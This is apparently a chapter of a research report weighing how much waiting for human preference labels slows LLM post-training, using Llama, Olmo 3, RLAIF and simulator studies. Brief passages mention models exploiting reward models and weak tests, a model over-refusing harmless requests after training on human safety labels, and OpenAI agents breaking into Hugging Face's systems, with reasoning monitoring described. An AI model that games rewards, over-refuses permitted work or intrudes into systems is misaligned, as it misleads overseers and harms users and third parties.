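Meta's preference labels also provided some human evaluation. Workers labeling the next batch compared answers from both the new version and the previous one, so their labels showed whether the new version had got worse. Touvron and colleagues describe this comparison as coming for free. It makes labeling time harder to classify, because the same week of work supplied training data for the next version and a test of the current one. Replacing the workers would have saved the week only if the team was willing to skip the test or have a model do it.

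The paper clearly describes one delay, which came at release. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because the company had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently. Red-teaming also requires people, but it tests safety rather than producing preference labels for training. Instant preference labels would have brought that release forward only if they had freed the people needed for red-teaming.

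### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, the team collected new preference labels and example answers, trained a reward model, and fine-tuned the language model on the best sampled answers. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference pairs instead of running reinforcement learning against a reward model. They trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time, but used only the most recent batches for DPO because these were the closest to on-policy.

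Fresh human labels were therefore still part of every round in 2024, but the paper gives no dates for the rounds and no delivery times for the labels. Its most detailed record of lost time covers pretraining, where the team counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and sorted them by cause, most of them hardware faults. A similar log for post-training would do much to show how often rounds waited for labels, and for how long. Without one, the paper doesn't show whether labeling delayed any of the six rounds.

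### Buying labels from a supplier

The schedules in the papers begin once labelers are at work, so they leave out the time a team without a standing contract needs to arrange the labeling. Lambert lists the operational complexity and cost of collection as one of the two main difficulties with preference data, along with the need for on-policy labels. The buyer has to find a supplier, which can be slow for a newcomer when demand is high, then agree a contract and write detailed instructions. For sought-after skills such as mathematics and coding, it has to book the work weeks ahead and can't easily postpone, because suppliers schedule their workers as tightly as laboratories schedule their chips. When Lambert's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, bought preference labels, they were delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks went on calibration, and the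 team hoped to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth. But it wasn't ready to make good use of the data, and in the last weeks it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. The lead time was long, yet by the end the labels were arriving sooner than the team could use them. A laboratory with a permanent contract avoids much of the setup, which may be why Anthropic and Meta could work to a weekly schedule while a first-time buyer needed more than a month to learn whether its labels were useful.

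### Idle time, engineering and decisions

Calculating how long labels delayed a round requires the date the labels arrived and the date everything else was ready for training. None of these papers gives both dates for any round. Ziegler and colleagues came closest. They described a program that paused automatically whenever it ran short of labels, but they didn't report how long the pauses lasted.

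Engineering time is also missing, except where a notable failure was reported. In one of the 2019 runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that labelers had been told to rate lowest, and the text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model's language natural. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. The run was wasted even though the labelers had done their part. The researchers suggested letting any labeler stop a run that was going wrong. The paper doesn't record how long it took to find the bug and start again.

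Papers record even less about decisions, but the InstructGPT paper has an example. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. The team in effect trained the model on one objective and tested it on another, a situation in which slow relabeling should be a problem. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training the model to refuse some requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. They don't blame the labelers' speed. The contractors could not have labeled for the new objective until the researchers had decided what it was, and a model labeling in their place would have needed the same decision.

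## Published schedules of training without new human labels

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), published by the Allen Institute for AI, includes a day-by-day account of how long it took to train an open model without collecting new preference labels from people. The largest reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family has 32 billion parameters and writes out its thinking before it answers. For preference tuning, the team followed Delta Learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. Nobody had to compare the answers, so the schedule gives a good idea of what takes up the time when no one is waiting for labels.

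### The nine days of Olmo 3

About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips that the institute had set aside for the project. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9:

| Post-training stage | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36 hours | Four runs side by side |
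| Evaluation, merging and confirming checkpoints | 12 hours | Followed the supervised runs |
| Preference tuning | About 2 days, by subtraction | 18 hours of planned work on an unstable cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | At least one day lost to faults |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates, which set how far each training step adjusts the model, in simultaneous runs on 256 chips each. Doing the runs one after another on 256 chips would have taken six days. They explain that they had to experiment because the theory of post-training is too undeveloped to predict the best settings for a new base model. They then spent about 12 hours testing the results, merging models and confirming which checkpoint to use. Testing uses a larger share of the computing in post-training than in pretraining, partly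 because reasoning models write long answers to test questions.

Trying the full set of learning rates for preference tuning took about 18 hours, but cluster instability spread the work over several days. The other stages leave about two days for it in the nine-day total, so faults may have added some 30 hours here and at least another 24 in reinforcement learning, together a quarter of the nine days. The published figures are round, so the true share could be somewhat different. By these figures, the team would have finished in a little under seven days on a stable cluster, or 1.33 times as fast. Faults can take a smaller share of pretraining. In *MAI 1*, a set of notes on a Microsoft model, Lockwood infers that faults, restarts and repeated work took 38.5 of the model's 510 hours of pretraining, less than 8 per cent.

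After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension used about 8 per cent as many chip-days as the cluster could supply in the original 56 days, but it made the schedule more than a third longer. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, describes the extra run as a large addition in time more than in total compute.

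### Adding a week of labels

Suppose the team had used human labels for preference tuning. Workers would have compared answers from the newly fine-tuned model, and the labels would have come back a week later, as each batch did for Llama 2. If all work had stopped that week, post-training would have taken 16 days instead of 9, so removing the wait would make it 16/9 = 1.78 times as fast.

This is the longest delay that a one-week wait could have caused, and it would have been longer than any stage in the actual schedule. A slow supplier could substantially delay a team that can finish post-training in nine days. However, Ettinger and colleagues price their chips at $2 an hour each, so leaving the whole cluster idle for a week would have cost about $344,000. That would have given the team a strong reason to start labeling earlier or find something else to run.

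The team could have started labeling earlier. If workers had started labeling the supervised model's answers during the 12 hours of evaluation, the total would have been 15.5 days and the speed-up 1.72. If they had compared answers from an earlier or smaller model during the 47 days of pretraining, the labels could have been ready before post-training began. These labels would not have been on-policy, but the pairs the team used did not depend on the new model's answers either.

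The speed-up from avoiding a week's wait also depends on which days are counted. Lambert remembers the original post-training as taking "only a couple of weeks". If that means 14 days, the speed-up is 1.5 times. If the 21 days for Olmo 3.1 are included, post-training took 30 days and the speed-up is 1.23 times. Over the 56 days from the start of pretraining, it is 1.13 times.

Faster software may have saved this team more time than a week of labeling would have added. Ettinger and colleagues report that their improvements made reinforcement learning four times as fast. At the original speed, the roughly four productive days of the final run would have taken 16 days, stretching post-training from 9 days to 21. The team might have settled for a shorter run, so 12 days is an upper estimate of the calendar time saved. Instant labels could not have removed this engineering constraint.

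### The time spent developing a recipe

The nine days cover only applying the recipe to the large model. The team had already developed it on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs.

Compute doesn't convert directly into time, because developers can run many small experiments at once. As a rough guide, ten times the work of a nine-day pass would occupy the same cluster for 90 days, and a hundred times for almost two and a half years. Olmo 3's development can't have taken that long, since its predecessor, OLMo 2, came out only a year earlier. Some of the development could also have happened while the large model was still in pretraining.

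If development takes D days and the project waits for labels k times, for a week each time, removing those waits speeds up the project by

S = 1 + 7k / (D + 9)

Here the wait in the final pass counts as one of the k. With a single wait, the gain soon becomes small. It holds up much better if development needs new labels too, for example once every 30 days:

| Days of recipe development | One wait, in the final pass | One more wait for every 30 days of development |
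|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 30 | 1.18 | 1.36 |
| 90 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| 180 | 1.04 | 1.26 |

To gain 1.78 from instant labels over a project with 90 days of development, the team would have to wait for labels 11 times, or once for every nine days of other work. A team that changes its idea of a good answer every week or two might wait almost that often, but a team that is mostly tuning learning rates would not.

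Much of the work in a final pass is tuning. For a new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, then searching again within the best part of it. He also recommends repeating the most promising settings with different random seeds, since two runs of the same recipe can produce noticeably different models. This tuning requires more training runs and enough testing to tell a better model from a lucky score, but no new labels. The Olmo team ran one coding benchmark ten times per model to get a stable result because it had few questions.

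The Olmo timeline is also limited as evidence of how fast post-training would have moved without AI feedback, because the recipe search was so large. No team would have ordered a new set of human labels for each of the thousands of experiments behind Tülu 3. A team relying on human labels would have tested fewer ideas, or tested them all on one set of labels. The work might have taken about as long but produced a weaker recipe.

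### Judgments inherited from other models

The Olmo team could do without new human labels partly because other developers had already collected so many. Its supervised data included synthetic examples with long passages of reasoning, and its preference pairs relied on one model being better than another. Models that can write good examples have generally been through post-training, often with human preference labels. Those labels were collected before the Olmo project began, so the time they took would be recorded in other developers' schedules, if anywhere.

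Relying on a stronger model's outputs matters little to a small team that wants to know how quickly it can produce a model today. It matters more to a claim about the whole field, since a developer at the frontier may have no better model to learn from. Developers can also choose not to use other models' outputs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained without the outputs of other companies' models. The team concedes that a model acquires abilities faster by imitation, but argues that those abilities are harder to steer and less robust over long training. The team started reinforcement learning from a model that had never seen a reasoning trace, and had to continue for thousands of steps.

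The Olmo schedule may therefore be short for two reasons unrelated to labeling speed. The team could start from examples generated by capable models, and it was training a modest-sized model for release to researchers. A frontier laboratory has more chips and engineers, but it also has larger models, longer tasks and a product to protect. Its post-training could take longer than nine days even if every label were available immediately.

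### How long a rollout takes

In reinforcement learning, chips may spend more time producing attempts at tasks than learning from them. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) divides each training step into four phases: generating rollouts, scoring them, updating the model, and sending the updated model to the chips that generate the next rollouts. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, generation took 49 per cent of the average step, and 58 per cent when the experimenters lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. They copied the lengths from real requests to a Microsoft cloud service, so the test measured timing but not how well the model learned. By Amdahl's law, instant generation would make the steps at most 1.96 times as fast in the first case and 2.38 times as fast in the second.

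The test also used synchronous training, in which every update waits for the whole batch of rollouts, so one long answer can hold up all the others. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) gives timings for small runs on eight H100s, where the longest answer in a step usually came close to the limit of 16,000 tokens, or word fragments. Generating an answer of that length took 157 seconds at 102 tokens a second and 446 seconds at 36. Over 300 steps, generation would take 13 hours at the faster speed and 37 hours at the slower one.

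Tasks that involve tools take much longer. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The medians varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
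| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a synchronous run needed 1,000 updates and each had to wait 93 minutes, the waiting would take 65 days. The actual wait would be longer, because 93 minutes is the median time for a software engineering attempt and each update would have to wait for the slowest attempt in its batch.

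Microsoft AI avoids most of this wait by training asynchronously in its large runs. Some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model, so a slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest of the work. The drawback is that some of the data comes from a slightly older version of the model, as it does when teams collect human labels in advance. The company's largest job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096, or 84 per cent, ran the model instead of updating it.

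Some waits remain even then. In a typical case, the system first makes 16 attempts at a task and drops the task if the model succeeds too often or too rarely for the results to be useful. If it keeps the task, it makes 128 more attempts. Neither stage involves human judgment, but a software engineering task would need about three hours to get through both if every attempt took the median time, and longer in practice.

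Tasks that use several agents at once may take longer still. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, argues that rollouts take up most of the time in such training. One of its examples is Kimi K2.5, whose developer reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Running the sub-agents in parallel saves time but increases the number of model calls the system must handle at once.

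AI feedback adds to this load because each model grader needs computing time. Safety monitoring adds to it too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20 per cent as much compute as running the models. These delays are much shorter than a week's wait for human labels, but they recur throughout training, while a team orders human labels at most once a round.

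### Runs that last for weeks or months

At Microsoft, reinforcement learning has grown from a short final stage into one of the longest parts of development. According to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*, the company built its training system, Rocket, for runs of several weeks or months on thousands of chips. In November 2026, it was using Rocket to train a model based on MAI-Base-2. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that pretraining the base model took 38 days on 16,000 chips in August and September, and that post-training was still in progress in mid-October.

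If pretraining finished on 30 September, about 55 days had passed by 24 November, when reinforcement learning was still under way. Neither report gives a start date for reinforcement learning, so some of that time may have gone to other work. But if post-training took at least 55 days, removing an additional one-week wait for labels would make it at most 1.13 times as fast, compared with 1.78 times for Olmo's nine days.

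The arrangement of the stages has also changed. Lambert outlines the sequence for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The developers first used pure reinforcement learning on the base model to obtain examples of reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned it again on selected answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Each stage needed the model from the one before, so a delay at any stage would have delayed the result.

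By 2026, several developers were training specialist models and then combining what the models had learned. Microsoft AI trained one specialist for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It used the specialists' answers to fine-tune a single model, then applied a light round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style.

When specialists train in parallel, human labels can arrive late without delaying the final model. In an invented example, a coding specialist needs 40 days to train, and a helpfulness specialist needs 20 days once its labels arrive. The labels can take up to 20 days without extending the schedule, because the coding specialist takes 40 days anyway. If they took 27 days, the cycle would last 47 days, and only the last 7 days of waiting would count as label wait, because instant labels would shorten the cycle to 40 days.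 Any wait for labels for the combined model would delay the final model, because nothing could train in parallel with the final stage.

Microsoft AI still used human preference as one of its training signals, and it used both human evaluation and benchmarks when adjusting the mixture of examples for the combined model. For its published comparisons, workers from the labeling company Surge AI judged answers to 1,276 tasks. They checked facts with a search engine and rated each answer on five qualities before choosing the better one. If each comparison took half an hour, which is only a guess, testing the model against one rival would take 638 hours of work, or a week for 16 people. A team that tried several mixtures and waited for human results on each could easily spend more time on evaluation than it had saved on training labels.

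### Post-training's share of the computing

The longer runs fit estimates by SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm that covers chips and AI. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart that divides the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by type of work. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67 per cent of the total to 7 per cent, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. The estimates for the later quarters are the least certain.

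The SemiAnalysis figure of 55 per cent looks rather high beside Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, which estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. A company with that split could not devote 55 per cent of its total compute to post-training. The SemiAnalysis figure could still be right if research took a larger share by the end of 2026, or if the two firms classify the work differently. The direction of change is easier to believe than the exact percentage. SemiAnalysis also claims, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

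A larger share of the compute doesn't necessarily mean a longer cycle, because the laboratories could be running more experiments in parallel, training larger models or making more attempts at each task. But it does suggest that waiting for labels now wastes more compute. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used about 1.6 per cent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, so a delay in the labels held up a small job. If a company gives half of its chips to post-training, a week's delay could leave those chips idle, so it has a strong reason to arrange its training so that it never has to wait for human labels.

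Removing human labels may also have helped make the runs so large. A reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons becomes unreliable after too much reinforcement learning. A program's tests don't become unreliable in quite the same way, although models can learn to exploit badly written ones, and developers can run them on millions of attempts. Laboratories could therefore have used the time they saved, and much more, for longer training. In that case, the cycle would have grown longer after laboratories stopped waiting for labels, even though that wait had once been a constraint.

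## Experiments that replace, reduce or refresh human labels

Dropping human labels saves time only if the resulting model is good enough to use. A team that trains on bad AI labels may have to repeat the round, which could take longer than waiting for human labels. Since 2022, researchers have compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, and training on fresh labels with training on old ones. They mostly measured quality and cost, but their results help show when a team could have skipped waiting for human labels and what it would have lost.

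### AI labels in place of human ones

Before training on AI labels, Bai and colleagues checked whether a model could judge responses well enough to supply them. They compared a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models answering multiple-choice questions. The test used 438 pairs of responses, 217 of which the team had written to be especially hard. The language models improved a good deal when they reasoned step by step, and the team expected those with more than 52 billion parameters to match the reward model, which suggests that AI labels were only just becoming good enough in late 2022.

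In the main test, workers found the assistant trained on AI labels for harmlessness significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels. Both assistants had learned helpfulness from human labels, so the test covered only half of the objective. The test was also uneven, because the workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the human-label assistant had learned from comparisons made under the old instructions. A fair comparison would have needed new human labels, which the team didn't collect.

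Although the comparison is uneven, it resembles the choice a team faces when it changes its objective and can immediately train on either old human labels or new AI labels. The AI labels were better here, but it remains unknown how much better new human labels would have been and whether they would have been worth the wait.

AI labels also needed adjusting. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it gave almost every choice a probability near 0 or 100 per cent, and the assistant learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Assistants trained for too long became harsh, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts.

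Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more cleanly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They had a large PaLM 2 model label pairs of answers that people had already labeled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. When people compared the two resulting models' answers directly, they preferred the AI-feedback version 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

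For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88 per cent of responses harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76 per cent from the model trained with human feedback and 64 per cent from the starting model. The human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming dataset, so some of the 12-point gap between the two trained models may reflect faults in that dataset rather than a general weakness of human labels.

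Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling. They also mentioned faster collection as a benefit but didn't time it. On summaries, agreement with human labels rose with the size of the judge, from 62.7 per cent for the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8 per cent for a larger one and 78.0 per cent for the largest. Human labelers agree with one another about 73 to 77 per cent of the time. Even when the smallest model supplied the labels for training a model of its own size, people preferred the trained model to the starting model 68 per cent of the time. That result matters to frontier developers, who may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

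The Google team also tried leaving out the reward model. Instead, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of those ratings weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 per cent of the time to those from a model trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. This method removes the need to collect labels and train a reward model, and the judge always scores the current model's answers, so the scores don't go out of date. But a general-purpose model has to score every answer, which adds computing time to every training step. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge to limit that time, and they don't report which version finished sooner.

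### Where AI labels fell short

A later experiment gave AI labels a worse result on some of the same data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, then trained models on the labels with direct preference optimization. The percentages below show how often the judge preferred each trained model to its starting version:

| Test | Judge | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
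|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Lee and colleagues) | People | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue (Lee and colleagues) | People | 63% | 64% |
| Summaries (Xu and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues (Xu and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 55.7% |

In the last test, training on AI labels produced no improvement. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the human labels on this dataset 74.7 per cent of the time, while PaLM 2 agreed with people on about 70 per cent of its sample of Anthropic dialogues, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have been an unusually poor judge. A judge's rate of agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful its labels will be. It is hard to say what made the difference, because the two experiments also used different training methods, and Xu and colleagues relied on an AI model to evaluate the results.

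A team deciding whether to skip human labels would probably have to collect some to find out which of these cases it was in. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a review from April 2026, many systems still use some human supervision to anchor the quality of AI labels.

### Using fewer human labels

Xu and colleagues wanted to get the benefit of human labels while collecting very few. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label. They trust the labels with strong support and have people check some of those with weak support, which are more likely to be wrong. They train the next reward model on the trusted labels and the human corrections, including several copies of each correction to give it more weight, and repeat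 the process.

Human labels for 6 per cent of the Anthropic dialogues raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent, and labels for 7 per cent of the summaries raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent. Models trained on the corrected labels beat their starting versions 58.1 and 62.3 per cent of the time, more often than the models trained entirely on human labels. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out noisy examples in the full human datasets. Without the human corrections, repeating the process five times on the dialogues raised accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.7 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the few human labels.

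Cutting labels by 94 per cent may shorten the wait by much less, or even lengthen it. In the earlier example, the week consisted of 3 days of preparation and 4 days of labeling. Six per cent of the labels would take only about a quarter of a day to label, but the team can't choose the second batch until it has trained a reward model on the first. If it used five batches and each took a day to come back, the process would take 3 + 5 = 8 days, plus the time to train the reward models, compared with 7 days to label everything at once. With two batches it would take 5 days plus training.

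Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches for a similar reason, since smaller batches require more GPU time and more round trips to human labelers. They don't report how long a round trip takes, and their experiment probably didn't involve any, because it used human labels already in the datasets. Their method would save a lot of time for a team whose labelers can't keep up with the volume, but much less for one that mostly waits for batches to start and come back.

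OpenAI tested a way to use few human labels when the objective changes, which is the case where Anthropic claimed a time saving. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that its developer periodically retrains to follow an updated policy on unsafe requests. They say human safety labels are costly and time-consuming to collect and maintain, and can go out of date when the policy changes. Unclear instructions can also force a team to collect labels again. In one of the paper's experiments, some workers favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

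Their method breaks the policy into simple statements about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

R(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature, such as one of the grader's probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. The team set the weights using comparisons that a model had generated. To write good instructions for the grader, the researchers labeled 518 replies themselves. At five minutes each, which is a guess, that would take about 43 hours, or roughly a day for five people.

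The rule-based model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for a model with no safety labels or rules. The human labels lowered the score, apparently because the model learned from them to refuse too many harmless requests, and the rules raised it by only 1.3 points. This is good evidence that a team can implement a detailed safety policy without thousands of new human labels, but weaker evidence that AI graders are better than people, because clearer instructions might have improved the human labels too.

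The grader had to be a capable model. The largest model tested averaged 93.6 per cent accuracy on the 518 replies, and the next largest averaged 74.8 per cent. A developer with only the smaller model might still have had to wait for human labels, so this method became practical only once models were good enough.

The experiment also leaves out the time it takes to agree on a new policy, because Mu and colleagues assume the relevant people have already discussed and agreed on it. Researchers then still have to write the statements, adjust the grader's instructions by hand, run reinforcement learning and test the result. Mu and colleagues don't report how long any of these steps took, so the time saved could be most of a round or a small part of one.

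### Simulated labels for research

A researcher comparing training methods needs a reliable answer about which method works better, not the best possible model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator built for this purpose, which replaces human labelers with language models. It uses 13 simulated labelers, made by varying the models and their instructions, and reverses a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand labels cost $6 from the simulator and about $300 from people.

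The team also expected to save time, estimating that an experiment would take hours in the simulator and days with human feedback. In a blog post about the project, the research centre Stanford CRFM (2023) says that the simulator reproduces the whole RLHF process in 24 hours for $200. These are round figures, but they are among the few direct comparisons of time in this literature.

Labeling could easily have been the longest step at this scale. The models had 7 billion parameters, and most training runs took less than two hours on one machine with eight chips. If new human labels took two days and training took two hours, labeling would take 96 per cent of the total time, and removing it could make the experiment up to 25 times as fast. However, the team bought human training labels only once, for about $3,000, and could reuse them for every method. The recurring human work was evaluation,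 at $242 per model. For repeated experiments on the same objective, the simulator would therefore save time mostly by evaluating models, not by labeling training data.

That time is worth saving only if the simulator gives the right answers. To check this, Dubois and colleagues ranked models trained and tested in the simulator, then compared the ranking with one based on human labels and human tests. The correlation was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This figure includes models from other developers, for which only the testing differed. Without them, the correlation was 0.94. The published win rates give the same figure for six models, whose two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Two of the six hadn't been trained on preference labels. The other four came out in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The result is encouraging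 but rests on very few methods.

When Dubois and colleagues simulated human labels with a single GPT-4 judge and no added noise, models seemed to keep improving the harder they optimized against the reward model. With real human labels, models improved up to a point and then got worse. The single judge's labels matched people's about as often as people agreed with one another, but they were too consistent. A team that trusted this judge would have trained for too long and found the mistake only when it tried human labels.

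The noisy simulator had the opposite problem, because its labels were poor for training a final model. Human evaluators preferred a model trained with reinforcement learning on human labels over an OpenAI model 55 per cent of the time. The same method won 50 per cent of the time with labels from the single GPT-4 judge and 43 per cent with labels from the noisy simulator, while the starting model won 44 per cent. The team therefore suggested developing methods in simulation and then training the chosen one on human labels. This would speed up the experiments before a final training round but would not shorten the round itself.

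The simulator relies on judges much stronger than the model in training, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that developers of state-of-the-art models won't have such judges. The tests used simple, single requests, so they don't show whether simulated judges could rank methods for long conversations or tasks that involve tools.

### Fresh labels and repeated rounds

The better fresh human labels are, the more a team loses by reusing old ones instead of waiting. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that workers preferred models trained with regularly updated labels, but those models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter models, each trained for helpfulness on about 44,000 comparisons with the same settings. One used only comparisons of early models' answers. The other used about 15,000 of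 those, 15,000 comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from models that the team updated roughly every week.

Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so newer labels helped even when the total number of labels stayed the same. A team that kept reusing its first dataset would have ended up with a worse assistant. But the test compared a single early dataset with one collected over several stages, so it can't show whether weekly updates are better than monthly ones. A team might have gained nearly all the benefit even if its labels arrived a few weeks late.

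In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter model over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers. In each round, they used this reward model to choose between the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions, then trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

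In the first round, the model exploited its reward model's errors so much that its true score collapsed. Later rounds largely prevented this, even when the researchers kept the training set the same size by sampling from old and new labels. This supports Anthropic's finding that fresh labels help beyond simply adding more data. Keeping all the labels from every round worked best.

But gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after four. If that holds for larger models, a team working towards a fixed objective gains little from running many more rounds.

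Suppose that four rounds add 10, 5, 2 and 1 points to a model's score, and that instant labels shorten each round from 16 days to 13. A team with instant labels finishes its third round on day 39, 9 days before a team without them. When it finishes its fourth round on day 52, it leads by only 1 point. The shorter cycle helps a team with a deadline, but it hardly changes how good the model eventually becomes. If the team then changes its objective, large early gains may be available again, which would make quick rounds more valuable.

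There are reasons to be careful with the finding. Some of the fading may come from adding relatively less data, since each round added 1,000 comparisons, which doubled the pool in the second round but increased it by only a third in the fourth. The models were also tiny by current standards. The artificial labeler was probably more consistent than people are, and noisier labels could make more rounds worthwhile.

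The model a team starts each round from also matters. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning to the original fine-tuned model each time. When they continued from the latest model instead, bad habits it had learned in earlier rounds were hard to correct. In that case, starting the next round sooner would only have meant more training on a model that still had those habits.

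### A timed comparison

Most of these experiments compared the quality of models trained on a fixed set of examples, often with human labels that existed before the experiment began. This is a sensible way to compare the quality of human and AI labels, but it leaves out the time a team would spend waiting for them. None of the experiments followed two working teams and measured how long each took to produce an acceptable model.

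In a direct experiment, two equally skilled teams would start with the same model, chips and budget. One would use human labels from a supplier already under contract, and the other would use AI feedback. Both would receive the same series of assignments. Some would change what counts as a good answer, while others would keep the objective and require a better model. For each assignment, the organizers would record how long each team took to produce a model that passed a fixed quality test.

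The quality test would need human judges who don't know which team made which model, because an AI judge might favour models trained on AI-generated labels. Judging time would count equally for both teams. Each team would have to be free to organize its own work, so that the human-label team could start labeling early and the AI-feedback team could use its judge to sort checkpoints. Having the teams swap methods halfway through would help separate the effect of the labels from the skill of the people. If a team never reached the required quality, the organizers would have to report that as a failure, since leaving it out would make the method look faster than it was.

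If AI feedback saved time on every kind of assignment, human labeling was a general constraint. If it saved time only when the objective changed, that would support Anthropic's narrower claim. If both teams took equally long on every assignment, something other than labeling limited their speed, at least for teams with those models and tools.

Such a test would take many months. If the time per round varied with a standard deviation of 3 days, and AI feedback saved 3 days per round, each team would need about 16 rounds for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. At 16 days a round, the human-label team would need 256 days. Few laboratories would want to have two teams duplicate work for that long, and the models available as judges would have improved by the end.

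A laboratory that still uses human labels could learn much of the same thing more cheaply by holding back the labels for two days in randomly chosen rounds and checking whether those rounds finished later. If the rounds finished on time, the labels had at least two days of slack, and faster delivery would not have helped. If they finished two days late, the labels were delaying the work, though the laboratory still wouldn't know how much time faster labeling could save before another step became the limit.

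## Update times observed in deployed systems

Companies that run AI products sometimes report how long an update took or what delayed it. These accounts are less rigorous than experiments, and most come from the company that built the system. But they cover steps that the experiments left out, such as releasing a model to users and deciding whether to keep it in service.

### Policy changes in content moderation

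The largest reduction in update time appears in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). A content policy is the set of rules moderators use to decide which posts to remove from a website. Changing one used to mean writing new rules, having people label posts under them and gathering feedback on the results. OpenAI says that GPT-4 cut this cycle from months to hours.

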